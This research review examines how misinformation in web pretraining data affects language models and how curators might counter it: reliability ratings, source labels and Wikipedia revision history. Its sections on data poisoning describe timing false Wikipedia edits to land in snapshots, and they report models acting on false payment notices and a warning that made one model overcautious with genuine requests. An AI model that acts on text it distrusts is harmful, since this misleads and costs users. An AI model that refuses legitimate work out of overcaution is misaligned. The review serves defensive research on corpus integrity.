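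A model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution when the errors were random, but about half when all the errors followed one consistent false rule. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, except with one false rule of a different design. When the consistent false version outnumbered the correct one by three to two, models assigned the false version a higher probability in 72% of cases, and at four to one they did so in 90%. They also didn't assign a higher probability to the true version of Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov had replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo".

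A model can discount scattered mistakes a little, but not a false claim that many pages repeat in the same form. Source ratings may work well against such claims if the claims come mostly from a few badly rated outlets. Ratings would help less with an honest mistake that spreads from one respectable site to another.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of false text more directly. They continued training finished models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 subjects, in styles from forum posts to encyclopedia articles.

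| False share of the added text | Answers that matched the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

Going from half false to one-tenth false thus removed most of the false answers. Weighting can produce a change of this size. Suppose 60 pages with a weight of 0.1 repeat a rumour and 40 pages of equal length, with a weight of 1, contradict it:

false share after weighting = (60 × 0.1) / (60 × 0.1 + 40 × 1) = 13%

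Without weights, the false share would be 60%. If all 100 pages came from unrated sites, weighting would change nothing.

The share of false text on a particular subject matters most, and it can be high even when the corpus as a whole is clean. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training corpus with medical misinformation. In a corpus the size of Dolma 3's training mix, that share would be 59 million tokens, or 59,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each. The poisoned models made more medical errors, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%. But they did as well as unpoisoned models on the usual medical benchmarks, so a curator who judges a filter only by benchmark scores could miss the damage.

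### Filtering beforehand or repairing afterwards

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that if a curator discovers a bad source after training, leaving it out of the next training stage isn't enough to correct the model. They trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then continued training on text that left out the affected countries. The number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

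Training on the matching true statements suppressed the false answers. In one experiment, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether the models could use the corrected facts in a game. A model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick the best match from eight cards. The corrected models' answers led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models given the same corrective training without ever being trained on the false statements reached 88.4%.

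That failure occurred when false statements had replaced the true ones. When the researchers instead added falsehoods alongside true statements, as on the real web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The correction tests also used only one model, with three runs per condition, so they don't show how often such damage would occur elsewhere.

A second experiment used Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so an engineer who searched for that number afterwards would have missed the other eight false accounts.

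Filtering before training is therefore the safer choice when a curator has good reason to distrust a source. Filtering needs only a rating, whereas repair needs a list of the facts the model got wrong and true text about each one. The result also matters for developers who save their best data for the end of training. Including more Wikipedia text at that stage may correct earlier errors because it contains the right facts, but merely leaving out bad pages probably won't. However, Tian and Rizoiu, like Churina and colleagues, added concentrated falsehoods to finished models, and the effect of a single wrong sentence among trillions of tokens may fade more easily.

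### The costs of leaving text out

A single rating per domain loses distinctions such as the one Wikipedia's editors make for Fox News. Wikipedia's list describes HuffPost as fairly reliable on non-political topics, but in articles on COVID-19, editors treated it so much like a bad source that D'Ignazi and colleagues' model gave it a 7% chance of being reliable. The list rates ResearchGate, a site where academics upload papers, as unreliable because it doesn't review uploads, yet much of its content is peer-reviewed work. Curators could weight each domain separately for each subject, since some already sort pages by topic. But they would need many more ratings, and they already have too few.

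Reliable outlets also make mistakes. *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022) reports that, under MBFC's definition, an outlet can have a "high" rating after failing a fact-check or two, and that a rating may be based on as few as ten headlines and five stories. According to *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024), NewsGuard gives 22 of 100 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 12.5 for regularly correcting errors. These ratings assess a publisher's habits, so they don't show whether a particular page is accurate. Weighting data by them only requires that highly rated outlets be more accurate on average. But it also repeats those outlets' errors, which is a reason to limit how often any page appears.

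A harder problem is that filters can remove some people from the corpus more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. They grouped people by gender and by whether they had a Western or post-colonial background. Three of the filters show the pattern:

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
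|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed mentions of women more often, partly because it targeted pornography, while the two quality filters removed more mentions of men. None of the seven filters used reliability ratings, and the benchmark measured who was mentioned on a page, not who wrote it. Curators therefore can't use it to determine whom a reliability filter would exclude, but it shows that a filter's effect on who is excluded can be large and hard to predict.

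Reliability ratings are most likely to disadvantage small communities whose websites no one has rated, and languages that English-speaking raters don't read. For example, applying the English blacklist to a Russian corpus would remove the widely cited lenta.ru. A neutral default weight would protect unrated sites. Curators could also repeat Stranisci and Hardmeier's count before and after applying their own ratings. They would be prudent to drop only sites that several independent raters reject, and to use mild weights for the rest.

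Finally, a model may need to be trained on some falsehoods to recognise them. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite research by Longpre and colleagues, who found that removing toxic text from pretraining made models worse at detecting toxicity. Something similar could well be true of misinformation. But dropping a conspiracy site doesn't remove the news reports, fact-checks and encyclopedia articles that describe its claims and explain why they are wrong. Developers can also add false text later with the right response attached. *Beyond Belief* (2026) does this with 249 pieces of generated misinformation. A user shows the model a message and asks the model to act on it, and the model learns to decline. Developers could also keep unreliable pages in pretraining and tell the model where they came from.

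## Can a model learn which sources to trust from labels?

A reader who doubts the Eiffel Tower's opening year in a Wikipedia article can check whether the footnote cites a historian or a hobbyist. A language model in pretraining normally can't do this, because curators leave each document's web address out of the training text.

A source label is text attached to a training document that identifies the document's source or rates its reliability. With labels, a model might learn what a hoax site claims without learning to repeat it as fact. For this to work, the model would have to learn differently from text with different labels and use what it had learned when answering questions.

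### What a label adds to a prediction

*Steerable by Design* (2026) explains the basic effect with a corpus that mixes just two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model has to work out from the preceding text which of the two it is reading, and its prediction is a blend:

p(next token | text) = p(next token | text, Wikipedia) × p(Wikipedia | text) + p(next token | text, Reddit) × p(Reddit | text)

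Suppose that "The Eiffel Tower opened in" continues with 1889 in 98% of cases on Wikipedia and 80% on Reddit (both numbers are invented). If the text so far is equally likely to come from either site, the best prediction gives 1889 a probability of 89%. If the text is labeled as coming from Wikipedia, the model can give 1889 a probability of 98%.

A model can learn to distinguish sources without labels, but Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) argue in *The SMeL Test* that it then has to rely mainly on superficial features of style, which are a poor guide to reliability.

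If labels are ordinary text, a dishonest publisher could print a flattering one at the top of a web page that a chatbot reads. *Steerable by Design* avoids this by feeding its labels, which describe features of the text, through a separate part of the model that text can't write to.

### Useful facts among junk

The clearest evidence that a label can change what a model stores comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They generated short biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and trained models on them from scratch. They then estimated how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter (one of its adjustable numbers). Models stored about two bits per parameter when they saw each person's facts 1,000 times, and about one when they saw them 100 times.

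The researchers then added junk, so that only one-eighth of the training tokens came from the useful biographies. The other seven-eighths described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that the model would see most of them once or not at all. In a second version, they put a special marker at the start of every useful biography. The table compares how much useful knowledge these models stored with the amount stored by a model trained without junk, which saw each person in the useful biographies 100 times.

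| Times the model saw each useful person | Loss without a marker | Loss with a marker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | None |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | Not reported |

A model with 100 million parameters would thus have stored about 100 million bits when trained without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the marker. Nothing in the training explained what the marker meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the marker to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest putting the domain name before every document in a corpus so that models can learn on their own which domains are most informative.

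However, the junk in this experiment was not false. The same program wrote the useful and the junk biographies, which differed only in how often their facts recurred. When the researchers filled seven-eighths of the training text with many variations on the biographies of just 1,000 people, this junk did no harm. The marker therefore identified facts that were worth storing because they would recur, and a rumour repeated on hundreds of websites would also qualify. The experiment shows that a label can influence which facts a model uses its limited storage for, but not that it leads the model to favour true ones.

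### Web addresses as labels

Metadata conditioning means training a model on documents that come with information about them, usually placed at the beginning. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a simple form of it, called MeCo, on real web text:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the domain it came from, such as en.wikipedia.org. The loss covers only the document itself, so the model reads the domain but doesn't learn to predict it.
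2. For the last 10%, the documents come without domains, so that the model gets used to ordinary text.

The second stage is necessary. A model that saw domains throughout training scored 28.8% on a set of difficult school science questions when tested without domains, compared with 42.7% for a model that had never seen them.

With both stages, a 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after training on 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training averaged 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. MeCo matched that result with a third less data and almost no extra computation.

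A gain of one percentage point is small, and Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per setting. With 1,000 questions per benchmark, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the individual results (up 5.2 points on one test, down 1.6 on another) mean little. The average is more convincing because it rose for models of four sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on three different web corpora.

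The labels' wording didn't seem to matter much during training. MeCo also worked when the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, and they concluded that a label helps mainly by grouping documents from the same source. This is encouraging, because a model that can group pages by source could in principle learn that some sources are right more often than others.

The MeCo model's test scores depended on the wording of the web address placed before each question. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with that of the trivia site Fact Monster. The model may have learned that trivia sites are more accurate, or only that their pages look more like test questions. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also raised scores, so a model might trust a hoax site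 with a respectable name more than it should.

Metadata conditioning has now been used to train a large model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model with 196 billion parameters from the Chinese company StepFun, describes starting each training text with a readable line that gives the text's type (such as book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. For the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was also trained to predict this line. After that, the developers kept the line but excluded it from the loss, assuming the model had learned to use it. They cite earlier research for the benefits and don't compare the model with one trained without these lines. None of the listed fields gives the source's reliability.

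### Labels that don't help

Only some kinds of label speed up training. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) put different labels before documents from FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of pages with high educational scores, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on them. They measured how much labelled text a model needed to match one trained on 100 billion tokens of unlabelled text.

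| Label | Average on nine benchmarks | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 100 billion |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 60 billion |
| Educational score, in steps of 0.1 | 47.3 | 60 billion |
| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3 | 80 billion |
| Educational score, in three levels | 46.6 | No saving |
| Topic and format, in 576 fixed combinations | 46.7 | No saving |

Only the fine-grained labels helped. Combining the web address with the fine-grained educational score made the model learn faster at first, but this advantage eventually disappeared.

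Wikipedia's source ratings are a coarse label with five categories, so these results are a reason for caution about using them. But the results don't rule it out, because the three levels of educational score covered only pages that had already passed FineWeb-Edu's filter and were therefore fairly similar. Ratings that range from a respected newspaper to a hoax site could give a model much more information. Fan and colleagues also measured benchmark scores, but a reliability label could make a model more accurate on disputed facts without making it learn faster overall.

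In another test, the researchers placed five new tokens with no assigned meaning before each document, and the average rose to 47.1. Part of a label's benefit may therefore have nothing to do with the information in it, so any test of reliability labels needs a comparison with uninformative ones. When the researchers put labels after the text, where the model had to predict them, the three-level educational score did help, with an average of 47.1. A reliability label at the end of a page would train the model to judge a source from its text, although the model might just learn to associate polished prose with a good rating.

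#### Short questions

Training with labels can even make a model perform worse when the labels are missing later. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with artificial languages, for which they knew exactly what each label revealed. Their program built each sentence in five steps and chose between two sets of rules at each step, which gave 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The labels revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices. Half of the training sentences had labels and half had blanks instead.

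The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it could finish it grammatically.

| Choices disclosed in training | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens given | 25 tokens given | 50 tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

A model trained with full labels never succeeded when given five tokens. With 25 or more, labelled training worked about as well as unlabelled training, or better.

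The blended prediction for Wikipedia and Reddit shows why. A model trained without source labels has to learn both what each source is likely to contain and how to recognise the source from a few words. Labels make that recognition unnecessary during training, so a model trained with them gets less practice at it. If the label is then missing and the text is short, the model can't identify which source's patterns to apply.

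People often ask chatbots short questions without any label, so this could be a serious drawback. MeCo's gains don't contradict it, because Gao and colleagues used long prompts in their main tests, with five worked examples before each question. They also ended training with only unlabelled text, which may have reduced the problem. Five words of real language give more clues than five symbols of an artificial grammar, so the collapse to 0% is probably an extreme case.

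### Learning from a source's record

None of these experiments tested whether a model absorbs more from a source that has been right before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, did, using a finished open model, Pythia, with 2.8 billion parameters. They chose 4,000 famous people and gave them meaningless aliases. The experiment then went as follows:

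1. **Building a record.** The researchers trained the model on definitions, each made up of a tag, an alias and a name, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. The two tags were random strings of six characters. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers. For example, one said that xyz was Cleopatra, and elsewhere the answer to what xyz did was "queen". Definitions with the second tag never fitted. One said that abc was Socrates, but the answers about abc described someone else.
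2. **New definitions.** They continued training on definitions of new aliases, again with both tags but without any questions or answers. All the new definitions were correct, and only the tag hinted at which ones to rely on.
3. **The test.** They asked the model questions about the people behind the new aliases.

The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times with new random tags and describe the differences as small but statistically significant. The difference was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because the model had learned how much to learn from each kind of text without being explicitly rewarded for it.

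The model predicted both kinds of definition equally well during training. It evidently learned the unreliable source's words but used them less afterwards. A curator would want roughly this effect from a label on a hoax site, and could not have detected it from the loss alone.

#### An unknown tag did better

One result doesn't fit this account. The researchers also included new definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one. However, when the researchers combined both training stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unfamiliar one. Pretraining is closer to this combined version because it mixes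 all kinds of documents together.

In another variation, the researchers made each tag's record 95% consistent instead of perfect, and the model sometimes followed the tag against the evidence. It absorbed wrong definitions with the good tag more than correct definitions with the bad tag, even though the training text included answers that showed which were right. A label that made a model learn more from a good newspaper could therefore also make the newspaper's occasional errors harder to correct.

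#### Why would this happen?

The researchers' main hypothesis concerns the direction in which each document shifts the model's parameters. If a definition and the answers about the same person shift them in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answers. The researchers measured the similarity as a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones:

alignment = average of cos(shift from a definition, shift from a related answer)

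After the first training stage, the alignment was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, including ones the model had not yet seen. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't explain what produces the alignment.

The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, so it doesn't depend on earlier pretraining. But it shrank when the model processed more documents before each update, and it almost disappeared when each update covered the whole dataset. The effect might therefore be weaker in pretraining, which uses large batches, although even a large batch is a very small fraction of a web corpus.

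An earlier experiment produced a similar result with named sources. In *Taken out of context* (2023), two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described chatbots in conflicting ways. Other training text, which named no source, agreed with TechNews in 75%, 90% or 100% of cases. At each of these levels, the trained model gave the answers of TechNews, the more reliable source.

In both experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text. That test is sensible when most of the text is correct, but on a subject where a false claim dominates the corpus, the sites that repeat it would look the most reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues make this point about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings. An editor's rating could help because it draws on evidence from outside the corpus, such as a publisher's corrections policy.

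### Do models act on what they know about sources?

Models already learn a good deal about publishers' reputations without labels. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that vision-language models' judgements of the credibility of eight news outlets correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, though the models made some clear misjudgements. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that larger models had stronger preferences between sources, particularly for news, and that models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources in a similar order. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), every model tested preferred information with a named source to information without one.

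A model that knows which source is better may not use that knowledge. Ahdritz and Kleiman tested this with documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could already know the answers. A language model wrote the documents in the style of particular sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy texts, and each document came with a matching web address. Every task included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often three models failed, with the range across sources.

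| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" when only an unreliable source has the answer | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Choose the reliable source when two sources disagree | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Write a summary without using the unreliable source | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

When asked separately, all the models could identify the better sources. In one case, Gemini first wrote that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary then mentioned a grant programme from the fan fiction by name.

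The models did best when they could compare two sources, so they were not ignoring the labels entirely. They mostly failed when the bad source was the only one with an answer. The instructions were to abstain in that case, though some people might prefer to get the answer with a warning. For a curator, this case is closest to the problem of a rare fact that appears on only one dubious page.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) looked at smaller differences between real news sites. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that an outlet had given a different figure and asked again. The 132 outlets varied in both reliability and popularity. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable of two outlets in 51% to 52% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if reliability had no effect. Popularity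 had about twice as much influence as reliability, though both effects were tiny.

The researchers separated two causes. The models had only moderate knowledge of which outlets were reliable. When asked to rate the outlets first, they gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.41 with those of experts. The models also often didn't apply the ratings they had just given, as the size of a model's changes had a correlation of only 0.46 with its own ratings. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which later models have since overtaken. Those later models may still have the problem, because newer and larger models in the sample were better at recognising accurate claims but no better at distinguishing reliable sources.

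*Beyond Belief* adds evidence from October 2026 about whether models act in line with their own credibility ratings. Five models, including Gemini-3.6-Flash, rated the credibility of 196 false notices on a scale from 1 to 7. A user then asked them to act on the notices, for instance by making a payment. Gemini acted on 27% of the notices it had rated 3 or lower, and the worst model acted on 99%.

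The pressure to comply with a user's direct request explains part of the result. When users only forwarded a notice and asked the model to deal with it appropriately, the models acted on 27% of the notices they distrusted, compared with 67% after a direct request. Asking for a rating also reduced harmful actions, which were 15 percentage points more common on average without that step.

A warning about misinformation reduced Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of genuine requests that Gemini carried out from 89% to 48%. Labels could make a model similarly overcautious if it learned to dismiss everything from a poorly rated source.

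These tests concern text that a model reads while answering, whereas pretraining labels are meant to affect what the model stores, so failure at one doesn't predict failure at the other. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest training with source labels as a possible remedy, since today's models learn from mostly unlabelled text.

### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a test of a language model pretrained with reliability labels made by editors, though several projects have come close. Korbak and colleagues (2023) pretrained models on text marked as good or bad, but the marks reflected human preferences about content, not the reliability of sources. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) found that even ChatGPT made little use of credibility levels in a prompt, then fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples whose documents carried such levels. Those models had already been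 pretrained, so the labels could not affect what the models had learned in pretraining.

*MAPLE* (2026) provides a good template for the missing experiment. It trained pairs of models with 500 million parameters on the same news articles, with and without labels for the web address, country and continent. Within each pair, the amount of text, the model's design and the training method stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the labels. A test of reliability labels could use the same method with five versions of one corpus, built from sites that editors have rated:

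| Version | What comes before each document | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The starting point |
| 2 | The domain | Whether the model can learn reliability by itself |
| 3 | The domain and the editors' rating | Whether the rating adds anything |
| 4 | The domain and a rating shuffled among the domains | Whether any label would do as well |
| 5 | Nothing, but low-rated sites appear less often | Whether simple weighting works just as well |

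Version 4 is essential because even meaningless tokens and codes have improved benchmark scores.

Researchers could measure the effect of ratings with planted facts, much like the aliases in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. They could invent 2,000 towers and add two opening years for each to the corpus, one on pages from well-rated sites and the other on pages from badly rated sites. They would assign the years at random and present both equally often and in the same style. After a final stage of unlabelled training, they would ask the model when each tower opened. If ratings had no influence, the model would choose the well-rated year in about half of the answers that gave either year. With 2,000 towers, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points, so a result of 55% would be clear evidence of an effect.

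The questions should be short and unlabelled, because labels did the most damage on such questions in the artificial grammars. The researchers should also test the model on true facts that appear only on badly rated sites, to see how much knowledge it loses because of the labels, and on errors that appear only on well-rated sites.

I expect the rating to add least for large websites, where the model can learn from thousands of pages how often the site agrees with others. It could add more for a site with 20 pages, because a rating lets the model apply what it has learned from other sites in the same category.

 

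Few small sites have ratings from editors, so a further version of the corpus could test ratings predicted by software.

The experiment would be affordable for a well-funded laboratory. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter and token:

6 × 1.6 billion parameters × 160 billion tokens ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ operations

Running each of the five versions three times would take about 2.3 × 10²² operations, roughly one twenty-thousandth of what the largest current training runs use, going by Mohri and colleagues' figure.

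## Could revision history help to keep bad text out of a corpus?

Source ratings and labels apply to whole websites, so they can't separate a good sentence on Wikipedia from one that a vandal has just changed. Wikipedia's revision history can separate them later, because it records which edits other people kept and which they undid. Corpora normally leave this record out, so a bad edit can stay in a snapshot long after editors have reverted it.

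### How much bad text does a snapshot catch?

At a random moment, few articles contain a fresh bad edit. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) put the average time to a revert on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. People make roughly 6,200 edits an hour there, so if 5% of them are bad (an assumed share), a snapshot contains about this many:

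6,200 × 0.05 × 2.5 ≈ 775 bad edits

That is about one per 10,000 articles. The estimate leaves out errors that nobody has reverted, but it suggests that vandalism just before a snapshot hardly affects Wikipedia's overall accuracy. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* also describes a snapshot as usually good enough for pretraining.

The danger is greater if someone times a false edit so that the snapshot includes it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits and snapshots, without changing any articles, that this could have succeeded for 6.5% of English articles. Across 35 other language editions, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and it was higher than the English figure in 22 of them. Multilingual corpora also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

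The researchers don't expect anyone to reach such percentages, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks those who misbehave. But someone who wants to spread one false claim may need to edit only one article.

### Waiting for the reverts

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikimedia could copy articles in a random order over 24 hours. An edit that lasted 2.5 hours would then get into the snapshot only about 10% of the time, if nobody restored it after the revert. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each copy for a while and apply any repairs that trusted editors made in the meantime. About half of the reverts they studied came within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would reduce the share of such edits that get through from 50% to 10%.

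The delay is the better defence because it works against both ordinary vandalism and deliberately timed edits. A random order helps only against deliberate timing, since ordinary vandals edit at all hours and their edits would get in at the same rate whatever the order. However, the fivefold reduction applies only to edits made shortly before the copy. An error that has been in an article for two years will probably still be there a day later. With the invented hoax lifespans used earlier, a one-day delay would remove only about 5% of the hoaxes in a snapshot.

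Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem before Carlini and colleagues published their paper, but there is no public sign that Wikimedia has adopted either defence. In January 2026, it decided to publish snapshots from a new system, monthly instead of twice a month. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) describes the new files as more stable and mentions neither a random order nor a delay. The new system draws on a table of revisions that software updates daily, and Wikimedia Phabricator describes a regular job that finds and restores missing revisions. The job makes the history more complete, but it would also restore missing edits by vandals.

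The estimates of exposure therefore describe an older procedure, and nobody appears to have repeated them for the new one. The old system still produces a widely used file of current articles, which Wikimedia has no plans to drop.

Six image datasets adopted another of Carlini and colleagues' proposals and include a digital fingerprint of each image, so that users can check whether they have downloaded the original. Fingerprints wouldn't help with Wikipedia, because a snapshot of a bad revision is still a faithful copy.

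### Scoring edits by what later editors keep

A full revert is only the clearest sign that other editors rejected a change. In *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, Adler and de Alfaro (2007) measured how much of each edit survived. They used the edit distance d between two versions, which is roughly the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or move to turn one version into the other. A replaced word counts as half. The score for an edit, judged by a later version, is:

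edit longevity = [d(previous, later) − d(new, later)] / d(previous, new)

The numerator is positive if the edit brought the article closer to what it later became. Suppose an editor adds a 40-word paragraph on the Eiffel Tower's lifts, so that d(previous, new) is 40. The table shows how the score depends on what the next editor does.

| Next editor's reaction | d(previous, later) | d(new, later) | Edit longevity |
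|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole paragraph | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Deletes 10 of the words | 30 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Rewrites every word at the same length | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Deletes 30 of the words | 10 | 30 | −0.5 |
| Reverts the edit | 0 | 40 | −1 |

Replaced words count as half, so an author still gets credit when someone rewrites the paragraph instead of deleting it. Adler and de Alfaro averaged the score over up to three later versions.

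#### From edits to authors

Authors gain reputation when others keep their work and lose it when others undo it. Everyone starts at 0.1, and unregistered users stay there. Leaving out some constants, each later version changes an earlier author's reputation in proportion to:

edit longevity × (size of the edit)^0.6 × log(1 + later editor's reputation)

Adler and de Alfaro also multiplied reputation losses by 19 and gave extra credit for new text that survived. They capped reputation at 22,026, so the judgement of an editor at the cap counts about 100 times as much as a newcomer's. Editors don't rate each other, so an editor who wants to damage a rival's reputation has to undo the rival's work, and loses reputation if others restore it.

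The researchers chose the system's constants using the Italian edition, then tested it on 4.8 million revisions of the French one. They computed each author's reputation only from events before an edit, and the edit's longevity only from events after it. An edit counted as short-lived if it scored −0.8 or less.

Measured in words, 5.7% of all edits by registered authors were short-lived, compared with 23.9% of edits by authors with a low reputation. Reputation predicted later deletion, but not precisely. Three-quarters of the low-reputation authors' edits were not short-lived, and about two-thirds of short-lived edits came from authors with a better reputation. Counting an author's previous edits worked almost as well as reputation, since 21.6% of edits by authors with a low count were short-lived.

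Deletion is also an imperfect sign of poor quality. Seven volunteers rated 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia as good, neutral or bad. They judged 66% of short-lived edits by low-reputation authors to be bad, but only 16% of those by authors with a higher reputation. Good edits disappear when news becomes outdated, when someone moves a passage to another article or when editors remove a maintenance notice that is no longer needed. A curator who relied on deletion alone would therefore misjudge many competent authors. The volunteers often disagreed, and they rated general quality but did not score factual accuracy separately.

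The system is weakest on small factual changes. Replacing 1889 with 1899 has an edit distance of only 0.5, so a revert lowers the vandal's reputation by about one-fourteenth as much as a revert of the 40-word paragraph does. The wrong year may well do more harm to a language model.

### Choosing a stable revision

Wikipedia's volunteers have used such scores to decide which version of an article to publish. Adler and de Alfaro's work grew into WikiTrust, a program that also scores individual words. In *Detecting Wikipedia vandalism using WikiTrust*, de Alfaro, Pye and Adler write that a word gains reputation when several different high-reputation authors revise the page. In 2009, Wikimedia's Erik Möller told The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, that one attraction of WikiTrust was that it might be able to choose a "best recent revision" automatically for offline copies.

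The volunteers who produced Version 0.8, an offline selection of articles, used code derived from WikiTrust. Wikipedia's Version 1.0 Editorial Team recalls that the selection appeared largely free of vandalism, and it planned to revive the method. This is encouraging, but it is the team's impression rather than a count of errors.

A simpler method needs no reputation scores. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset for studying how French Wikipedia's editors regulate its text, starts from that edition's full revision history. A program computes a fingerprint of each version. If a version's fingerprint matches that of one of the 15 before it, someone has restored the earlier version, and the program marks everything in between as reverted. The program then leaves out both the reverts and the edits they undid.

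A curator could use the same rule to build in a delay without Wikimedia's help:

1. Choose a cut-off date, such as 1 March.
2. Download the revision history a month later.
3. Remove every version that someone had reverted by then.
4. Take the latest remaining version from before the cut-off.

Suppose a vandal changes the tower's opening year to 1899 five minutes before the cut-off and an editor reverts it five minutes after. An ordinary snapshot would contain the wrong year, but this procedure selects the version before the vandal's edit. The text is up to a month older than it could be, which matters little given how old Dolma 3's copy of Wikipedia was. However, the procedure misses partial repairs. If the editor corrects the year and also adds a comma, the result doesn't match any earlier version.

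A stricter rule that kept only text that has survived for, say, a year would also discard recent corrections and bring back the errors they fixed. Most edits by registered authors survive, so the newest version is usually the best guess unless there is specific evidence against it.

If a curator can't wait, a revert-risk score could provide such evidence. Wikimedia Enterprise's dataset of about 10.5 million English and French articles, updated in May 2026, includes a score for the copied version of each article. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that users either accept the latest edit or wait for the next one, depending on how much risk they want to take.

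These scores need a high threshold. In an example from Wikimedia Enterprise, an editor with 1,632 edits tried to simplify one cell of a table about the 2024 Summer Olympics, and the model gave the edit a 72% chance of being reverted. A curator who rejected every edit above 50% would have excluded it.

Brand-new articles have no earlier version to use instead. English Wikipedia keeps them out of search engines for 90 days unless a patroller has reviewed them, and curators could apply the same rule. This would keep out some hoaxes and unreviewed chatbot articles, but it would also leave out recent subjects.

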